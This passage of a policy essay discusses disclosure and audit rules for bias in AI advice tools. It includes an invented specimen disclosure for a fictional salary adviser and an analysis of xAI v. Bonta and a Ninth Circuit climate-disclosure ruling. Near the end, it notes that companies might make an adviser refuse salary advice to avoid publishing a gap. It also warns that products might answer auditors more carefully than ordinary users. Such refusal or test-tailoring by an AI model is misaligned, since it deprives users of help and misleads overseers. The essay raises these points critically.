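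The rule could require a new audit after any change to the model, the memory feature or the relevant instructions, and every three months even if nothing has changed. Without the fixed schedule, a company could avoid audits by calling each update too small to matter. Automated audits are easy to repeat, and a company could rerun a failed one until it passed by chance, so it should have to publish the results of every run.

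### Access for outside auditors

Outsiders can already send requests to most commercial models, as Born and colleagues did. But tests run through an API may leave out the system prompt and stored user profile that the finished product uses. The rule could require developers to give researchers accounts on that product, permission to send large numbers of requests, and a version that stays unchanged until the audit ends.

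A company might recognise these accounts and give them more careful answers. Auditors could check for that by sending some of the same requests from ordinary accounts.

Checking the data items requires more access. An approved auditor could search the training text on the company's computers and take away only the counts. This would reveal false entries without releasing the text. However, the company would have to pay for staff and security, and the text could still leak.

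The auditor's findings should be public by default. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, but 84% were approved after human review. Medicare officials had also demanded corrections from four of the six vendors without announcing it, which the public learned because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

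### A specimen disclosure

Here is what a fictional salary adviser might publish. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, tested in November with its normal system prompt |
| Pre-training text | Web pages 70%, code 15%, books 9%, news 6%; 78% of the total is in English |
| When people wrote it | Since 2015, 52%; 2000 to 2014, 14%; before 2000, 7%; unknown, 27% |
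| Difference in PMI ("she" minus "he") | "Part-time" +1.2; "stock options" −0.9 |
| Post-training | 40,000 coaching conversations, 38% of them with women; 30 raters, 11 of them women |
| Instruction to raters | Prefer advice that suits the user's likely circumstances |
| Mitigation | A copy of the model that can't see the user's identity suggests the salary |
| Side effect | The adviser used relevant personal facts correctly in 86% of 200 test requests, down from 94% |
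| Retesting | After each relevant change, and every three months |
| Outside access | 100,000 free requests a year for each approved research team |

The company ran the audit with 1,568 answers per group, spread over 50 jobs:

| Result | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary suggested to men | $121,400 | $120,900 |
| Average salary suggested to women | $118,900 | $120,700 |
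| Average salary, gender unstated | $121,000 | $120,800 |
| Advice gap (95% interval) | $2,500 ($1,800 to $3,200) | $200 (−$500 to $900) |
| Women advised to ask for flexible hours | 46% | 44% |
| Men advised to ask for flexible hours | 31% | 33% |

The remedy closed most of the salary gap, mainly by raising the salaries suggested to women. It hardly affected the advice on flexible hours, because the blinded copy suggests only the salary. The company could tell users: "In our tests, this adviser suggested similar pay to men and women, but recommended flexible hours to women more often."

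No reader could have worked out the original $2,500 gap from the first table, but the data entries point to two possible causes of the remaining difference. A passage with "she" is 2.3 times as likely to contain "part-time" as a passage with "he", and the instruction to raters encourages them to guess at a user's circumstances. The company could rewrite that instruction, train a new version and run the audit again.

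### xAI's case against California

In the United States, a company could challenge such a rule as unconstitutional. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, tests how much a state can make AI developers reveal.

Its first claim is about trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI argues that details of its training data are property that loses its value once competitors see it. On appeal, it said that even a partial account of its sources could show them what to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

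Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. The day after it sued, xAI had also posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

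Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also published summaries. If California accepts such general descriptions, the argument that the law destroys trade secrets becomes harder to make. He also thinks xAI's claim is stronger because the law reaches back to 2022, covering models whose developers didn't expect to have to describe the data. A new rule could avoid that problem by covering only future models. SB 53, another California AI law, lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, and a rule for advisory models could do the same for the data items.

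xAI's second claim is that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The outcome depends largely on which test the courts use. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a law that is narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

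Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under intermediate scrutiny but had not shown that it was likely to win. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but left open whether further evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value.

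This creates a tradeoff for California. A summary vague enough to reveal no secrets is of little use to anyone, and adding detail makes it more useful but also strengthens the trade secret claim. Audit results largely avoid this conflict, since a company can report a $2,500 gap without revealing where its text came from.

xAI's claim about bias could be a stronger objection to an advisory rule than it was to AB 2013. xAI argued that California wanted to influence what the company's models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal rejected this because nothing in the statute's wording supported it, and the phrase about biases that xAI quoted came from a labour group. An advisory rule that required companies to measure differences between men and women would give xAI's argument more support.

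xAI also claimed that the law is too vague, since it doesn't define "dataset" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal was unconvinced, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. A rule that specified the requests, the groups and the number of answers would be much less open to this objection.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on 18 November. California's attorney general had told the court that the law compels factual information and called this "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remained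 in force.

### What the climate ruling adds

Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit partly answered Forrest's question in a case about climate disclosures. It let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably could not make them report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains or assess their financial risks from climate change.

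The court treated the first group of disclosures as commercial speech because they were facts about a company's own operations that mattered to investors. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), it compared them to product warnings and noted that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Supply-chain emissions, by contrast, concerned other companies' conduct. The risk reports required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains.

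If the court reasons the same way about AI, requiring companies to disclose audit results looks fairly safe. The gap between the average salaries a product suggests to women and to men is a fact about that product, and users have an obvious interest in it. Requiring the company to call the gap "discriminatory", or to predict its effect on women's careers, would be much riskier. The form should ask for the gap in dollars and let the company add an explanation.

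The ruling also supports dividing the duties between provider and deployer. A start-up that had to describe the pre-training text of another company's model would lack the data and have to guess, much as a company does when estimating its suppliers' emissions.

California also had evidence that reporting works, and the court credited studies in which requiring companies to report their own emissions reduced them by about 7% to 8%. The audits discussed so far did not test whether publishing an advice gap leads a company to reduce it, so a state defending an advisory rule would have less evidence that it works. The climate decision was split and preliminary, and further appeals could change it.

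### Data or test results?

The strongest argument for disclosing training data is that tests find only the biases someone thought to look for. An American company might audit its advisory model for gender and racial bias but never for caste bias. If its data summary showed a large amount of Indian text, an outside researcher might think to check for it. Data disclosures also help copyright owners, and they help researchers find out why a model gives biased advice. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free speech group's account of its brief supporting California, argues that large companies control information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can help users make informed decisions.

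Companies, however, have legitimate reasons to keep their training data secret. Good training text is expensive to find and clean, and a competitor that learned how a company built its dataset could save that money. Even with this information, readers would struggle to predict a model's bias, as the experiments on training text showed.

Test results are easier to understand and check, since an outsider can repeat an audit without seeing any training text. Their main weakness is that companies will work to improve whatever the rule measures. A company might equalise its model's salary advice for the 50 jobs in the test and ignore the others. A good result could also give users too much confidence in advice that is equally poor for everyone.

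Both kinds of disclosure could lead a company to stop giving advice. It might decide that refusing to suggest a salary is safer than publishing a gap, and users who can't afford a human adviser would lose the most. Reporting refusals would make this visible but wouldn't prevent it.

If a legislature could require only one of these disclosures, audit results would help people who ask for advice more than the data items would. The data items would be more useful to researchers, and companies could give the most sensitive ones to approved auditors instead of publishing them.
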